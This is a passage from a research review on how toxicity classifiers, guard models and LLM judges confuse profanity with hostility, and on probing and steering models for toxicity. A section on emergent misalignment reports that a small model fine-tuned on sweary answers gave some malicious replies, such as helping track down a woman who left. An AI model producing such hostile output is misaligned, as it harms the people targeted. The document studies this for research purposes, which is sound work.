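Röttger and colleagues conclude that Perspective and the BERT models can distinguish hateful from harmless uses of some profane words. But the classifiers could simply be detecting group names. In the hateful examples, the profanity is directed at a named group, while the harmless examples include remarks about forgotten keys and wanting to leave. A stricter test would include friendly sentences that contain both profanity and a group's name.

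The results for clean-worded hostility have a similar weakness. Perspective caught 85 per cent of the implicit derogation, but it also flagged 96 per cent of the harmless negations, so it may have been responding to a group's name near a harsh word rather than to hostile meaning. It didn't flag every mention of a group, since it correctly passed 84 per cent of the neutral statements. The 85 per cent figure is also imprecise, because the 140 cases seem to come from only 20 templates, each filled with seven group names.

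Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one weakness. Failures are more informative because they can reveal a specific error. A classifier that flags "No immigrant deserves to die" has failed to account for how "no" changes the sentence's meaning, regardless of how it handles profanity.

### Human ratings after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues made a language model less toxic and compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of its text before and after the change. They filtered toxic documents out of its training data, discarded toxic outputs, and steered its activations, using these methods alone and in combination. Perspective's scores fell sharply. Given a toxic prompt and 25 attempts, the original model had an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one continuation that scored above 0.5. The strongest combination of filters reduced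 this to 8 per cent.

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. On average, versions with lower Perspective scores also received lower toxicity ratings from people, so the methods had worked to some extent. But people and Perspective disagreed much more about the continuations that still scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, people judged most of these harmless.

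This could happen even if the classifier were no worse than before. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of toxic texts and 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 10 per cent of a model's outputs are toxic, about 18 per cent of the flagged outputs will be harmless. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 1 per cent, about 71 per cent of the flagged outputs will be harmless. Lowering the score further would then mostly remove harmless text.

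Welbl and colleagues found that mentions of identity were disproportionately common among the false alarms. Among the continuations from one heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". Dialect had a similar effect. When prompted with tweets in African-American English, the same model had a 22 per cent chance of producing at least one high-scoring continuation, compared with 14 per cent for tweets in the dialect associated with white Americans. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity after both kinds of prompt, but with only 100 samples of each, they could have missed a small difference.

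Welbl and colleagues oversampled high-scoring continuations for people to read, because random samples would have contained very few. This made false alarms easier to study but left fewer low-scoring continuations in which people might have found hostility that Perspective missed. They recommend defining sub-types of toxicity and building a separate test set for each.

### Hostility that older classifiers missed

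Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested five classifiers on hostile replies that language models had written without openly abusive words. Every classifier missed more than half of the replies that human annotators had judged toxic. The researchers then trained a new classifier partly on labelled examples of such replies. It caught about four-fifths of the toxic replies in the test, with no loss of recall on an older dataset of toxic conversations.

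The improvement shows that a small classifier can learn to recognise at least some hostility that contains no rude words. However, the same language models wrote the training and test examples, so the classifier may have learned features of their style. Many of the replies rely on sarcasm or euphemism, which makes them implicitly toxic but not always good intrinsic test cases.

Wen and colleagues also ran the five classifiers on existing datasets. The table shows the percentage of toxic texts that three of them missed. Davinci003 is a language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge.

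| Classifier | Tweets collected using offensive keywords | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 14% | 72% | 73% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 73% | 68% | 75% |
| Davinci003 | 6% | 9% | 11% |

Perspective's miss rate was about five times as high on the two datasets with little profanity as on the keyword tweets, as we would expect if it relied heavily on rude words. The paper nevertheless calls the classifiers' performance on existing datasets "impressive", which describes Davinci003 much better than Perspective. But the comparison includes no harmless texts, so Davinci003 could have achieved its low miss rates partly by flagging too much.

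### Indirect hostility and a high accuracy

Perspective is still running in October 2026, although Jigsaw said it would accept no new access requests after February. Nobody will be able to repeat these audits on it after it closes at the end of the year. Anyone can still train a classifier on Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from about 50 news websites, and recent classifiers trained on it have the same difficulty with indirect hostility.

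In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 20,000 of these comments and tested it on 4,000 others. It reached an accuracy of 94 per cent and an AUROC of 0.94. The accuracy is based on the following counts.

| | Flagged as toxic | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 196 | 120 |
| Non-toxic comments | 118 | 3,566 |

The paper's text gives 3,566 as the number of comments the model classified correctly, but that counts only the non-toxic ones. The model also caught 196 toxic comments, which brings the total to 3,762 of 4,000, or 94 per cent, and matches the reported accuracy.

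Only 316 of the comments were toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 92 per cent of the time. The model caught 62 per cent of the toxic comments, with a 95 per cent interval from about 57 to 67. It missed the other 38 per cent and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the non-toxic comments. Dhara and Sheth infer from the similar numbers of false alarms and misses that the model favours neither kind of mistake, but those numbers are similar, despite the different rates, because there were so many more non-toxic comments.

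Dhara and Sheth describe the missed comments as indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. They used two methods to estimate how much each word contributed to a decision. In the false alarms, one method occasionally gave most of the weight to a single word, such as a swear word or a political term. In the misses, no word carried much weight. This fits a classifier that relies on surface cues, but Dhara and Sheth looked at selected examples and don't say how many of the 120 misses were indirect.

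One of their published false alarms also shows that the labels may be wrong. The comment sarcastically describes a politician who supposedly enjoys looking down on the masses. The dataset labels it non-toxic, but many readers would see contempt in it, so flagging it is at least defensible.

### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

Twitch, a live-streaming site, offers streamers a tool called AutoMod that holds back chat messages it classifies as harmful. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets through private channels, with AutoMod's filters for discriminatory content set to the maximum. AutoMod flagged 22 per cent of the hateful comments overall, but only 6.8 per cent of those from ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus.

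Some labels in those two datasets are doubtful, as the previous section explained, but labelling errors can't account for such a low rate. Even if two in five of the comments labelled hateful were harmless, and AutoMod had flagged none of those, it would have caught only about 11 per cent of the truly hateful ones.

When Shukla and colleagues added slurs to hateful messages that had got through Twitch's AutoMod, it blocked every one. A slur adds contempt as well as a surface cue, so this result alone doesn't prove that AutoMod ignores meaning. The harmless messages are better evidence. AutoMod blocked up to 89.5 per cent of examples that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses. The study tested the filters for discrimination, not the separate profanity setting, so its figures don't cover ordinary swearing.

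Many platforms and AI developers now use guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four of them with general-purpose language models on about 200 texts, half of them harmful, from each of several datasets. The table gives the guard models' average results over six datasets, including ToxiGen.

| Guard model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
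|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 35% |
| WildGuard | 13% | 11% |
| ShieldGemma | 4% | 50% |
| Aegis | 19% | 17% |

These averages include requests for dangerous help as well as hostile remarks, so they don't measure how well a guard model handles clean-worded hostility alone. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, which explains many of its misses. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the datasets.

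A low average false alarm rate can also hide a high rate on one kind of text. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without contempt. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of two of the three slurs at high rates. It also labels each flagged text with a category of harm, and the label was nearly always hate, whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory. Perspective also did poorly on reclaimed slurs in HateCheck, classifying only 28 per cent correctly.

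### Language models as judges

Hu reports ToxiGen results for general-purpose language models separately. The test used 100 statements that people had rated clearly toxic and 100 rated clearly harmless, which excluded the most disputed statements. Since ToxiGen contains little profanity, this is a reasonable test of whether models can tell clean-worded hostility from harmless statements on the same subjects. The last column averages the accuracy on toxic and harmless statements, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

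| Model | Harmless statements flagged | Toxic statements missed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% | 70% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% | 53% |

Llama and Mistral caught nearly all the toxic statements, but they flagged so many harmless ones that their recall is almost meaningless. Both flagged someone's remark that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. OLMo made the opposite mistake and failed to flag the intrinsically toxic statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, did well on both toxic and harmless statements. At least some language models can therefore separate clean-worded hostility from harmless text about the same groups without special training.

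OLMo's misses may reflect a preference for one answer letter rather than a failure to recognise hostility. Hu asked every model to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to let it through, and swapped the letters in tests on three other datasets. On one of these, which asks whether everyday actions are wrong, the swap reduced OLMo's miss rate from 80 to 2 per cent and raised its false alarm rate from 3 to 73 per cent. The letter preference affected its answers more than the content of the texts did. An AUROC would be more informative here, and it can be calculated from the models' confidence in each answer, which Hu has released.

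These six models date from 2023 and 2024, and larger or newer ones may do better. The newest model Hu tested, gpt-5.4-mini, flagged 10 per cent of harmless texts and missed 19 per cent of harmful ones, averaged over seven datasets. The paper gives no separate figures for ToxiGen.

Harmless swearing has received less attention in this recent work. The closest evidence comes from *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which compared how language models handled comments with and without offensive terms, all of which people had labelled as harmless. All eleven models wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive terms. Commercial models made fewer of these mistakes than open ones, and larger models made fewer than smaller ones from the same family.

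Offensive terms explain only some of these errors, since about half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained none. GPT-3.5 Turbo also made this kind of error, judging the comment "Yes you are." to be toxic when it appeared without context. Across the study's three datasets, only about 16 per cent of the harmless comments contained offensive terms, so if the even split applies to all three together, GPT-4o was about five times as likely to flag a harmless comment that had such a term as one that did not.

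To find out why, the researchers asked the models to imagine who had written each short comment and in what situation. The imagined situations involved debate, politics or conspiracy theories more often for comments a model had wrongly flagged than for comments it had judged correctly. Adding a few words about a topic to the start of a comment also changed how often models flagged it. Language models may therefore use the likely subject of a comment as a surface cue, much as older classifiers use swear words.

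The study doesn't give a separate rate for harmless profanity. It defines "offensive terms" as words that express explicit hostility or discrimination, which includes insults and slurs but may exclude a cheerful "damn". It also relied on GPT-4o-mini to identify the comments containing these terms. None of these recent studies repeats Surge AI's comparison of harmless and toxic profanity, so it remains unclear how often current systems flag friendly swearing.

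### When flagging profanity is not a mistake

As the first section showed, flagging friendly swearing is a mistake only under some definitions of toxicity. Surge AI accepts that marking all profanity as toxic can make sense as a first filter before human review, or on a site where parents don't want their children to see swear words. El Attar and colleagues define toxicity to include all vulgar language. Under that definition, Perspective correctly scored 61 per cent of the harmless posts above 0.9, and its mistake would be leaving the other 39 per cent below that threshold.

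Jigsaw told Perspective's annotators not to count positive swearing as toxic, so the instructions don't fully explain the classifier's false alarms on harmless swearing. But the annotators could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, which may explain some of the false alarms.

A broader definition of toxicity doesn't justify the misses. Perspective should have flagged "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" under Jigsaw's definition, regardless of how that definition treats swearing, because the sentence is disrespectful and likely to make someone leave a discussion. It should have flagged much of the clean-worded hostility it missed in ToxiGen for the same reason.

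Rudeness also cannot explain why classifiers flag text that isn't rude, such as a statement that no immigrant deserves to die or a description of coming out to one's parents. Neither is toxic under any reasonable definition. These mistakes come from other cues, such as group names and harsh words, so a classifier that stopped reacting to profanity could still make them.

Some misses are also consistent with what a classifier was designed to detect. A guard model whose policy covers only four kinds of harm need not flag a fifth, and a hate speech classifier need not flag an insult unrelated to a person's group. But a researcher who uses such a system to measure toxicity in general will still get a misleading result.

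## Whether language models represent toxicity apart from swearing

The audits in the previous section judged classifiers by their answers. Researchers can also examine a language model's activations to see whether they distinguish hostile meaning from rude words. Several studies have found that activations contain a lot of information about toxicity, but they did not test their probes on hostile text without rude words and matched controls, so their evidence is indirect.

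### Probing for Perspective's scores

In *Aligned Probing* (2026), Waldis, Gautam and colleagues examined more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. The models wrote 25 continuations of each of about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web pages. The Perspective API scored the prompts and continuations for general toxicity, profanity, insult, sexually explicit content, identity attack and threat.

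At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the prompt's tokens and, separately, over the continuation's tokens. They fitted linear probes to predict Perspective's scores from these averages, and judged each probe by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 if the two are unrelated. The four scenarios differ in which text the activations come from and which text's score the probe predicts. The table gives the highest correlation in each scenario, averaged over six models and the six attributes.

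| Scenario | Activations come from | Probe predicts the score of | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt | The prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | The continuation | The prompt | 0.73 |
| Output | The continuation | The continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | The prompt | The most toxic of the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

The Forward result shows that activations still contain information about the prompt's toxicity while the model writes. The Backward result shows that the prompt's activations partly predict how toxic the worst continuation will be. More toxic prompts tended to get more toxic continuations, so a probe can make some of these predictions by recognising that the prompt is toxic, without detecting any plan to write a toxic continuation.

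These correlations are all with Perspective's scores, and Perspective missed most of the hostile text in ToxiGen that used clean language. A correlation of 0.83 shows that the activations contain much of what Perspective responds to, which may be largely rude words. Perspective's scores for general toxicity, profanity and insult also correlate strongly with one another in this data, so a probe for general toxicity could do well by detecting profanity.

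### Attributes that depend on single words

Threat and identity attack correlate only weakly with the other attributes, so they are more useful for separating hostile meaning from swearing. To measure how much each attribute depends on single words, Waldis and colleagues had Perspective score every word of a prompt separately. If t(I) is the score of the whole prompt I, and t(w) is the score of one of its words alone, the prompt's word sensitivity is

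ζ = max t(w) − t(I),

where the maximum is over all the words in the prompt. Suppose that "damn" alone scores 0.7 for profanity and "It's damn easy" scores 0.5. Then ζ is 0.2. If no word in "I will be waiting outside your house tonight" scores above 0.1 for threat, but the whole sentence scores 0.6, then ζ is −0.5. (These scores are invented.)

The average was positive for sexually explicit content, profanity and general toxicity, but around zero or negative for insult, identity attack and threat. Sexual words usually keep their sexual meaning in isolation, so one word can be enough to make a prompt explicit. A threat needs a target and an intended harm, and a single word rarely conveys both. For example, "kill" could come from a death threat or from a phrase like "kill an hour".

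The measure has two weaknesses. It takes the highest score among the words, so one badly scored word can raise the result. It also averages over every prompt, and most prompts contain no threat. The average threat score was only 0.04, so for many prompts both terms in the formula must be close to zero. A ζ near zero then shows that there was no threat to measure, and is weak evidence about whether threats depend on context.

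The probes predicted scores for context-dependent attributes such as threat less accurately than scores for general toxicity. Information about identity attacks was strongest at layer 7, whereas information about sexually explicit content was strongest in earlier layers. This is consistent with the language model processing individual words first and then combining them into the meaning of the sentence. But the probes may also have predicted threat less accurately because they had few high threat scores to learn from.

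Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made the prompt's toxicity easier to read from the activations. The improvement was larger for attributes that depend less on single words, especially threat and insult, which better recognition of swear words would not easily explain. This is the study's best evidence that models represent some hostility apart from rude words, although it relies on Perspective to label prompts as threatening or insulting.

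### What an untrained network can separate

Maruyama and Pace found that a probe can get an excellent score before the model has learned anything. They used 39 copies of the language model Olmo 3 7B, saved at different stages of its training. Their harmful examples were requests in seven categories, including violence, privacy violation and hate speech, with 1,000 per category for fitting the probes. Their harmless examples were ordinary requests from a separate dataset, Alpaca. For each category and each copy of the model, the probe was the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

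On held-out requests from the same datasets, the AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near initialisation, when the model's weights were still close to random. Such a network has had almost no chance to learn what words mean, so it can hardly represent whether a request is harmful. But it still gives each token its own random vector, which is the same every time the token appears, so the activations contain information about which words are in the request.

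A simplified model shows why this is enough. Suppose that a request's activation is the average of its tokens' random lists. Let r_t be the list for token t, scaled to length one. Let p(t) be the average share of token t in the harmful requests and q(t) its average share in the harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is then

v = Σ (p(t) − q(t)) r_t.

Long lists of random numbers are almost perpendicular to one another, so when v scores a new request, each token contributes roughly p(t) − q(t), divided by the number of tokens. The score is high if the request uses words that were more common in the harmful examples, so the probe is a word-frequency classifier. A real untrained network distorts the lists as they pass through its layers, but the measured AUROC suggests that enough information survives for the probe to work.

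For comparison, Maruyama and Pace fitted a probe to separate true from false statements about cities. Its AUROC started much lower and rose gradually during training, so the method doesn't give a high score near initialisation on every dataset. They suspect the city statements contained fewer of the cues that separated the requests.

Maruyama and Pace describe their work as exploratory, and it should count as unreviewed. They submitted it to the forum LessWrong, which automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written or edited with language models. The rule concerns the writing rather than the experiments, for which they have released code. The result also suggests an easy check for toxicity probes, fitting the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy scores almost as well, the test hasn't shown that the trained model represents hostility.

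### What happened when the test requests changed

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test requests while keeping their meaning, and left the probes unchanged. Near initialisation, the AUROC fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. It improved unevenly during training and was high by the final stages. Most of the probes' early success had therefore depended on words shared between the fitting data and the test.

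An AUROC of 0.8 is still too high for an almost random network, so other cues must have remained. The rewriting instructions may have added one. They required harmful requests to match the fitting data in average length and punctuation but had no such requirement for harmless requests, so the two groups could have differed in length or punctuation after the rewriting.

For a stricter test, Maruyama and Pace used datasets from *False Sense of Security*, a 2025 paper that attributed the poor performance of such probes on new data to superficial patterns. In one version, each harmful request is matched with a harmless one that has the same sentence structure. The AUROC on this version was between about 0.5 and 0.7 near initialisation and rose more steadily with training.

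In another version, a language model had also paraphrased the harmless counterparts, with instructions in *False Sense of Security* to keep the meaning but change the phrasing and sentence structure. The harmful requests were unchanged, but the probes again scored high at early stages of training. Paraphrasing only the harmless side had apparently given them a new difference to detect. Anyone who uses a language model to write matched controls for an intrinsic test set could make the same mistake.

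The later improvement on requests with matched structure suggests that training adds something useful, but this may be knowledge about single words rather than whole requests. The harmless counterparts replace the harmful content, so words such as "bomb" can still appear only in the harmful requests. Training tends to give related words similar activations, so a probe fitted on requests about bombs could recognise a request about explosives. A test needs matched controls that change the claim but hardly any of the words to show that a probe responds to the meaning of a whole sentence.

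Maruyama and Pace also repeated the fitting 20 times with randomly assigned labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, as expected from guessing, but individual results varied widely at later stages of training. A single probe can therefore score well on a trained model by chance, and repeating the fitting with random labels shows how high that score can be.

Both studies concern harmful requests, which are different from toxic remarks. A request for help with fraud can be polite, and a toxic remark such as "People like you should not have a say in this" need not contain a request. Maruyama and Pace found that the hate speech direction was further from the general harm direction than the violence direction was. Their numbers therefore can't be applied to toxicity, but the problem of shared vocabulary also applies to toxic comments, and may be worse for them because swear words are such convenient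 cues.

### Predicting toxicity from the topic

A probe could also succeed by recognising a text's topic. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, measured how well topic alone separates toxic from non-toxic text. They too used RealToxicityPrompts, labelling prompts toxic if their released score was at least 0.5 and non-toxic if it was 0.25 or less. They dropped the prompts in between and balanced the two classes, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

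They then sorted the prompts into 20 topics with a program that groups sentences by similarity. Predictions of toxicity based only on a prompt's topic were right 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 86.8 per cent for probes using activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so topic alone achieved 58 per cent of the probes' improvement over guessing (21.4 of 36.8 percentage points).

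Topic and wording overlap, so this doesn't mean that topic was responsible for 58 per cent of the probes' success. The "topics" may also include more than subject matter. The program grouped the prompts with their rude words included, so one group could have consisted mainly of insults or sweary complaints. A cleaner test would remove the rude words before grouping the prompts.

Even so, 50 per cent is too low a baseline for this dataset. A toxicity probe that is right 75 per cent of the time may have learned little beyond topic. Topic also limits how much information about toxicity researchers can remove. Simai and colleagues point out that no method can reduce the accuracy of toxicity predictions below 71.4 per cent without also removing information about content. Matched controls avoid both problems.

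### Removing a "toxic subspace"

*Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021), an earlier study, claimed to have found and removed toxicity itself. It used BERT, which represents a sentence as a list of numbers called an embedding. The study proposed that toxicity occupies a small subspace, defined by a few directions, and that removing those directions would leave the rest of the meaning intact.

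The researchers made their own toxic/neutral pairs by masking words. A classifier scored every version of a toxic sentence with one word masked, and they kept the version it rated least toxic. They repeated this until the estimated probability of toxicity fell below 0.25, stopping early if the embedding changed too much. In "you're a complete idiot if that's what you think", this masked "idiot".

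Wang and colleagues subtracted each masked sentence's embedding from the original sentence's embedding and applied principal component analysis to the differences. They included each difference twice, once with its sign reversed, so that the average was zero and the analysis kept the change common to all the pairs, which the usual version discarded in the earlier worked example. They chose seven directions as the toxic subspace and removed the part of each embedding that lay along them.

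Before the removal, a classifier flagged 867 of 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments and 134 of 1,000 harmless ones. Afterwards, it flagged 14 toxic comments and 6 harmless ones. Removing the directions found in Wikipedia comments also worked on Civil Comments, where the classifier still flagged only 3 of 1,000 toxic comments.

But the method was very unlikely to find intrinsic toxicity, because its pairs differ only in words that a classifier associated with toxicity, and it used only sentences that a classifier had confidently labelled toxic. The masked side of each pair also contains a mask symbol that the toxic side lacks, so the subspace may partly represent that symbol.

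The evaluation was also weak because Wang and colleagues fitted the classifier before removing the subspace and did not refit it. After the removal, the classifier labeled almost everything harmless, which can happen when the embeddings only shift to the harmless side of its threshold. A new classifier fitted to the edited embeddings might still have separated toxic from harmless comments.

They also overstate how well the method preserved meaning. On new datasets, the average cosine similarity between the original and edited embeddings was between 0.68 and 0.81. The squared cosine equals the share of an embedding's squared length that remains after this kind of removal, so these averages imply that removing seven directions took away roughly a third to a half of the squared length. The study didn't generate any text from the edited embeddings, so it can't show how much of the meaning survived.

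### Readable information and used information

Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use the information a probe can read, and they tried to address this in two ways. They first compared models and found that the prompt's toxicity was easier to read in models with less toxic output. In the Forward scenario, with toxic prompts, the correlation was −0.89. But the comparison included instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning changed both measures, possibly through separate mechanisms.

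They then skipped layers 2 to 10 of an OLMo model, one at a time, and measured the toxicity of its most toxic continuation. On average, toxicity rose by 2.0 points, presumably out of 100. The largest average rise was 6.2 points, from skipping layer 7. Profanity rose by up to 16.0 points, while threats increased only slightly.

Waldis and colleagues conclude that information about a prompt's toxicity causes a model to write less toxic text, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Skipping a layer removes everything the layer computes, which could have made the model more likely to swear for unrelated reasons. A better test would remove only the toxicity direction and compare the effect with removing a random direction of the same size. If the model does use the information, the small change in threats suggests that the information matters more for profanity than for hostility that depends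 on context.

They also tested models after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, in this case to make it less toxic. Information about toxicity became harder for probes to read, especially in the later layers, but so did information about unrelated properties such as prompt length. A drop in a toxicity probe's accuracy therefore need not mean that training removed information about toxicity in particular.

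A probe can also miss information that a model represents, so poor results for threats don't prove that models fail to represent them. Waldis and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, which could have diluted information present at only one position. A linear probe also misses information that isn't arranged along a direction.

### Teaching a model to swear

Changing a model's training can reveal links that probes miss. If training a model only to swear also made it hostile, swearing and hostility must be connected somewhere in the model. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher megasilverfist, describes such an experiment.

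The experiment built on work by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment*, an account of the original experiment, neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason caused the effect.

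megasilverfist asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to describe topics taken from the titles of Wikipedia articles. A second model added frequent swearing to the answers, with instructions to keep the facts and advice unchanged. Two models then checked each rewritten answer and rejected it if it insulted the reader, demeaned a group or added speculation. About 2,000 answers passed. One copy of Llama was trained on the rewritten answers and a control copy on the originals. Both then answered open questions from the insecure-code study, such as what they would wish for.

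The automatic judge was biased against profanity. It gave 10 out of 100 to a profane but harmless answer about a seed vault. Telling the judge to ignore tone and switching to a different judge model reduced the bias but did not remove it. Relying on the automatic score alone would therefore have exaggerated the effect, because the judge made the same mistake as a classifier that flags friendly swearing.

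megasilverfist therefore read the 75 answers that the judge had rated worst. The post gives the number of clearly malicious ones as "1075", almost certainly 10/75 with the fraction bar missing. Two more were selfish but not malicious. The control model gave no malicious answers. In one of the answers from the swearing model, the speaker wanted help to find a woman who had left him, including where she was living. Deleting the swear words would not make that request harmless. Most of the others were merely gruff, strange or politically radical, and the share of malicious answers among all the model's answers must be lower than 10 in 75, unless the judge missed many.

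The result suggests that swearing and hostility are linked in the model, so that training on one can increase the other. megasilverfist thinks the model adopted the character of someone who swears a lot, and that some such characters in its original training text are unpleasant. The post also reports that models without this training gave some misaligned answers when told to swear, which would mean the link existed before the training.

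The evidence for a link is still weak. megasilverfist checked only 30 of the accepted training answers by hand. Even if none of those 30 contained hostility, up to about 10 per cent of the data, or 200 answers, could have. The control model was trained on all the original answers, including those whose rewritten versions had failed the checks, so the two training sets differed in more than swearing. The experiment also covered only one small model.

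*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a similar effect after training on harmless answers that mentioned excrement. Training on answers that break the norms of polite conversation may therefore be enough to change a model's behaviour, even without profanity. A control model trained on odd but polite answers would help to show whether the change comes from impoliteness or from oddness.

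Even if swearing and hostility are entangled in a model, it could represent them with separate directions that tend to be active together, as the two often occur together in human writing. In a later note, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, megasilverfist reports that the directions taken from misaligned models fall into several distinct clusters. The note gives no figures, and a fuller account was still in progress.

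Another possibility is that training changed only how often the model swears, and that each swear word then made a hostile continuation more likely. megasilverfist proposes testing this by giving the original model the start of a sweary answer, up to the first swear word, and letting it finish. If the original model becomes hostile as often as the trained model, training need not have changed anything except word choice.

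## Whether steering removes hostile meaning or only rude words

Researchers usually judge steering by how far it lowers a toxicity classifier's score for a model's output. A model that would normally write "People like you are too damn stupid to have a say in this" might, after steering, write "People like you are not clever enough to have a say in this", which is cleaner but still hostile, or "People like you should have more of a say in this", which is friendly. A classifier that relies on rude words could give both a low score. Some methods have lowered scores on datasets with little profanity, so steering may do more than remove swear words, but unreliable scoring makes it hard to tell how much more.

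### Features chosen with rude words

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, looked for toxicity with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at once. From the activations x, it computes a long list of feature strengths,

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where σ turns negative or very small values into zero. It then rebuilds the activations as W_dec h + b_dec. Each feature has its own direction, which is one column of W_dec, and ideally stands for one recognisable concept.

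To find toxic features, the researchers fed the model a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory words and noted which features activated most. They read automatically generated descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant ones, which left three to eight per layer. They then subtracted the features' directions from the model's activations in one of three ways: at every token, at every token of any text in which a toxic feature activated, or only at the tokens where a toxic feature activated.

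The third way can miss hostile text that contains no rude words. If no token activates a chosen feature strongly enough, the method subtracts nothing and leaves the model's output unchanged. Features chosen for their response to rude words may well stay inactive throughout "People like you should not have a say in this".

Goyal and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B on 1,199 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to produce very toxic continuations. They scored the output with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Switching a feature off lowered the average score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Subtracting one feature's direction at every token lowered it more, to 0.11 in Gemma and almost zero in GPT-2 at the highest strength. But a language model acting as judge rated nearly all of GPT-2's output at that strength incoherent, while Gemma's stayed about as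 fluent as before.

The researchers also scored one set of outputs with the Perspective API, and its scores correlated with Detoxify's at 0.91, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one classifier. But both classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's comments, so both may miss the same hostility when it contains no profanity.

Removing toxicity from a model's output should not remove its knowledge of the subject. To check this, Goyal and colleagues asked a steered chat version of Gemma about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful. They read the answers and found that the model had kept its knowledge of both, although the steering had censored or garbled some of the toxic words. They call this the ideal outcome. However, the answers were harmless, so the steering had removed rude words from text that was not hostile.

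The main results don't separate hostile text with profanity from hostile text without it, so they can't show whether hostile meaning also declined. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing features may overlook toxicity that depends on context. When they used an autoencoder with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000, single toxic features split into several narrower ones. This made steering with one feature less effective, but it might let researchers compare a feature for swearing with a feature for contempt.

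### Steering with word counts

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, present SWAI, a method that ignores activations and uses only word counts. It counts how often each token appears in toxic and in harmless text. Without a smoothing term that the researchers add, the score of a token is

s = log [c_T / (N_T − c_T)] − log [c_H / (N_H − c_H)],

where c_T is the number of times the token appears among the N_T tokens of toxic text, and c_H and N_H are the same counts for harmless text. If "damn" appears 200 times in 100,000 tokens of toxic text and 20 times in 100,000 tokens of harmless text, its score is about 2.3. A word that is equally common in both scores 0. SWAI then divides each score by its standard error, so that rare words don't get high scores by chance.

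A language model gives each candidate for the next token a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. SWAI takes the most likely candidates and adds a fixed bonus to the logits of those most typical of the desired kind of text. The score for how typical a token is stays the same in every sentence. None of the words in "People like you should not have a say in this" is likely to be much more common in toxic text than in harmless text, so SWAI has almost no way to discourage that sentence.

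An and colleagues tested SWAI on RealToxicityPrompts, with GPT-4o judging whether each output was toxic. The test seems to have included steering towards toxic text, since they criticise ordinary prompting for failing to produce toxic continuations when required. SWAI was right 78.3 per cent of the time and prompting 50.3 per cent.

These accuracies are not directly comparable. SWAI's published figures are consistent with a test of 300 outputs, 104 of which were meant to be toxic. The judge would have called 40 of those 104 toxic, and one of the other 196. The figures for prompting are consistent with a test of 400 outputs, half of them meant to be toxic. A method that never produced anything toxic would therefore score 65 per cent on SWAI's test and 50 per cent on the prompting test, so part of SWAI's lead comes from its test having a smaller share of outputs that were meant to be toxic.

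The results also don't show whether the 40 toxic outputs were hostile or merely full of swearing. SWAI is still useful as a baseline for other methods. If a steering vector reduces hostility without profanity no more than a table of word scores does, there is little reason to think the vector represents hostile meaning.

### Separate vectors for threats and identity attacks

*DAPI* gives evidence that a single toxicity vector can depend on words almost as much. The researchers fitted a probe on Jigsaw's comments and compared its vector with the vectors that GPT-2 uses for individual tokens. The six closest tokens they list are all swear words or vulgar insults. They attribute this to the data, in which Jigsaw's annotators labelled 8,449 comments as obscene and 7,877 as insulting, but only 1,405 as identity attacks and 478 as threats.

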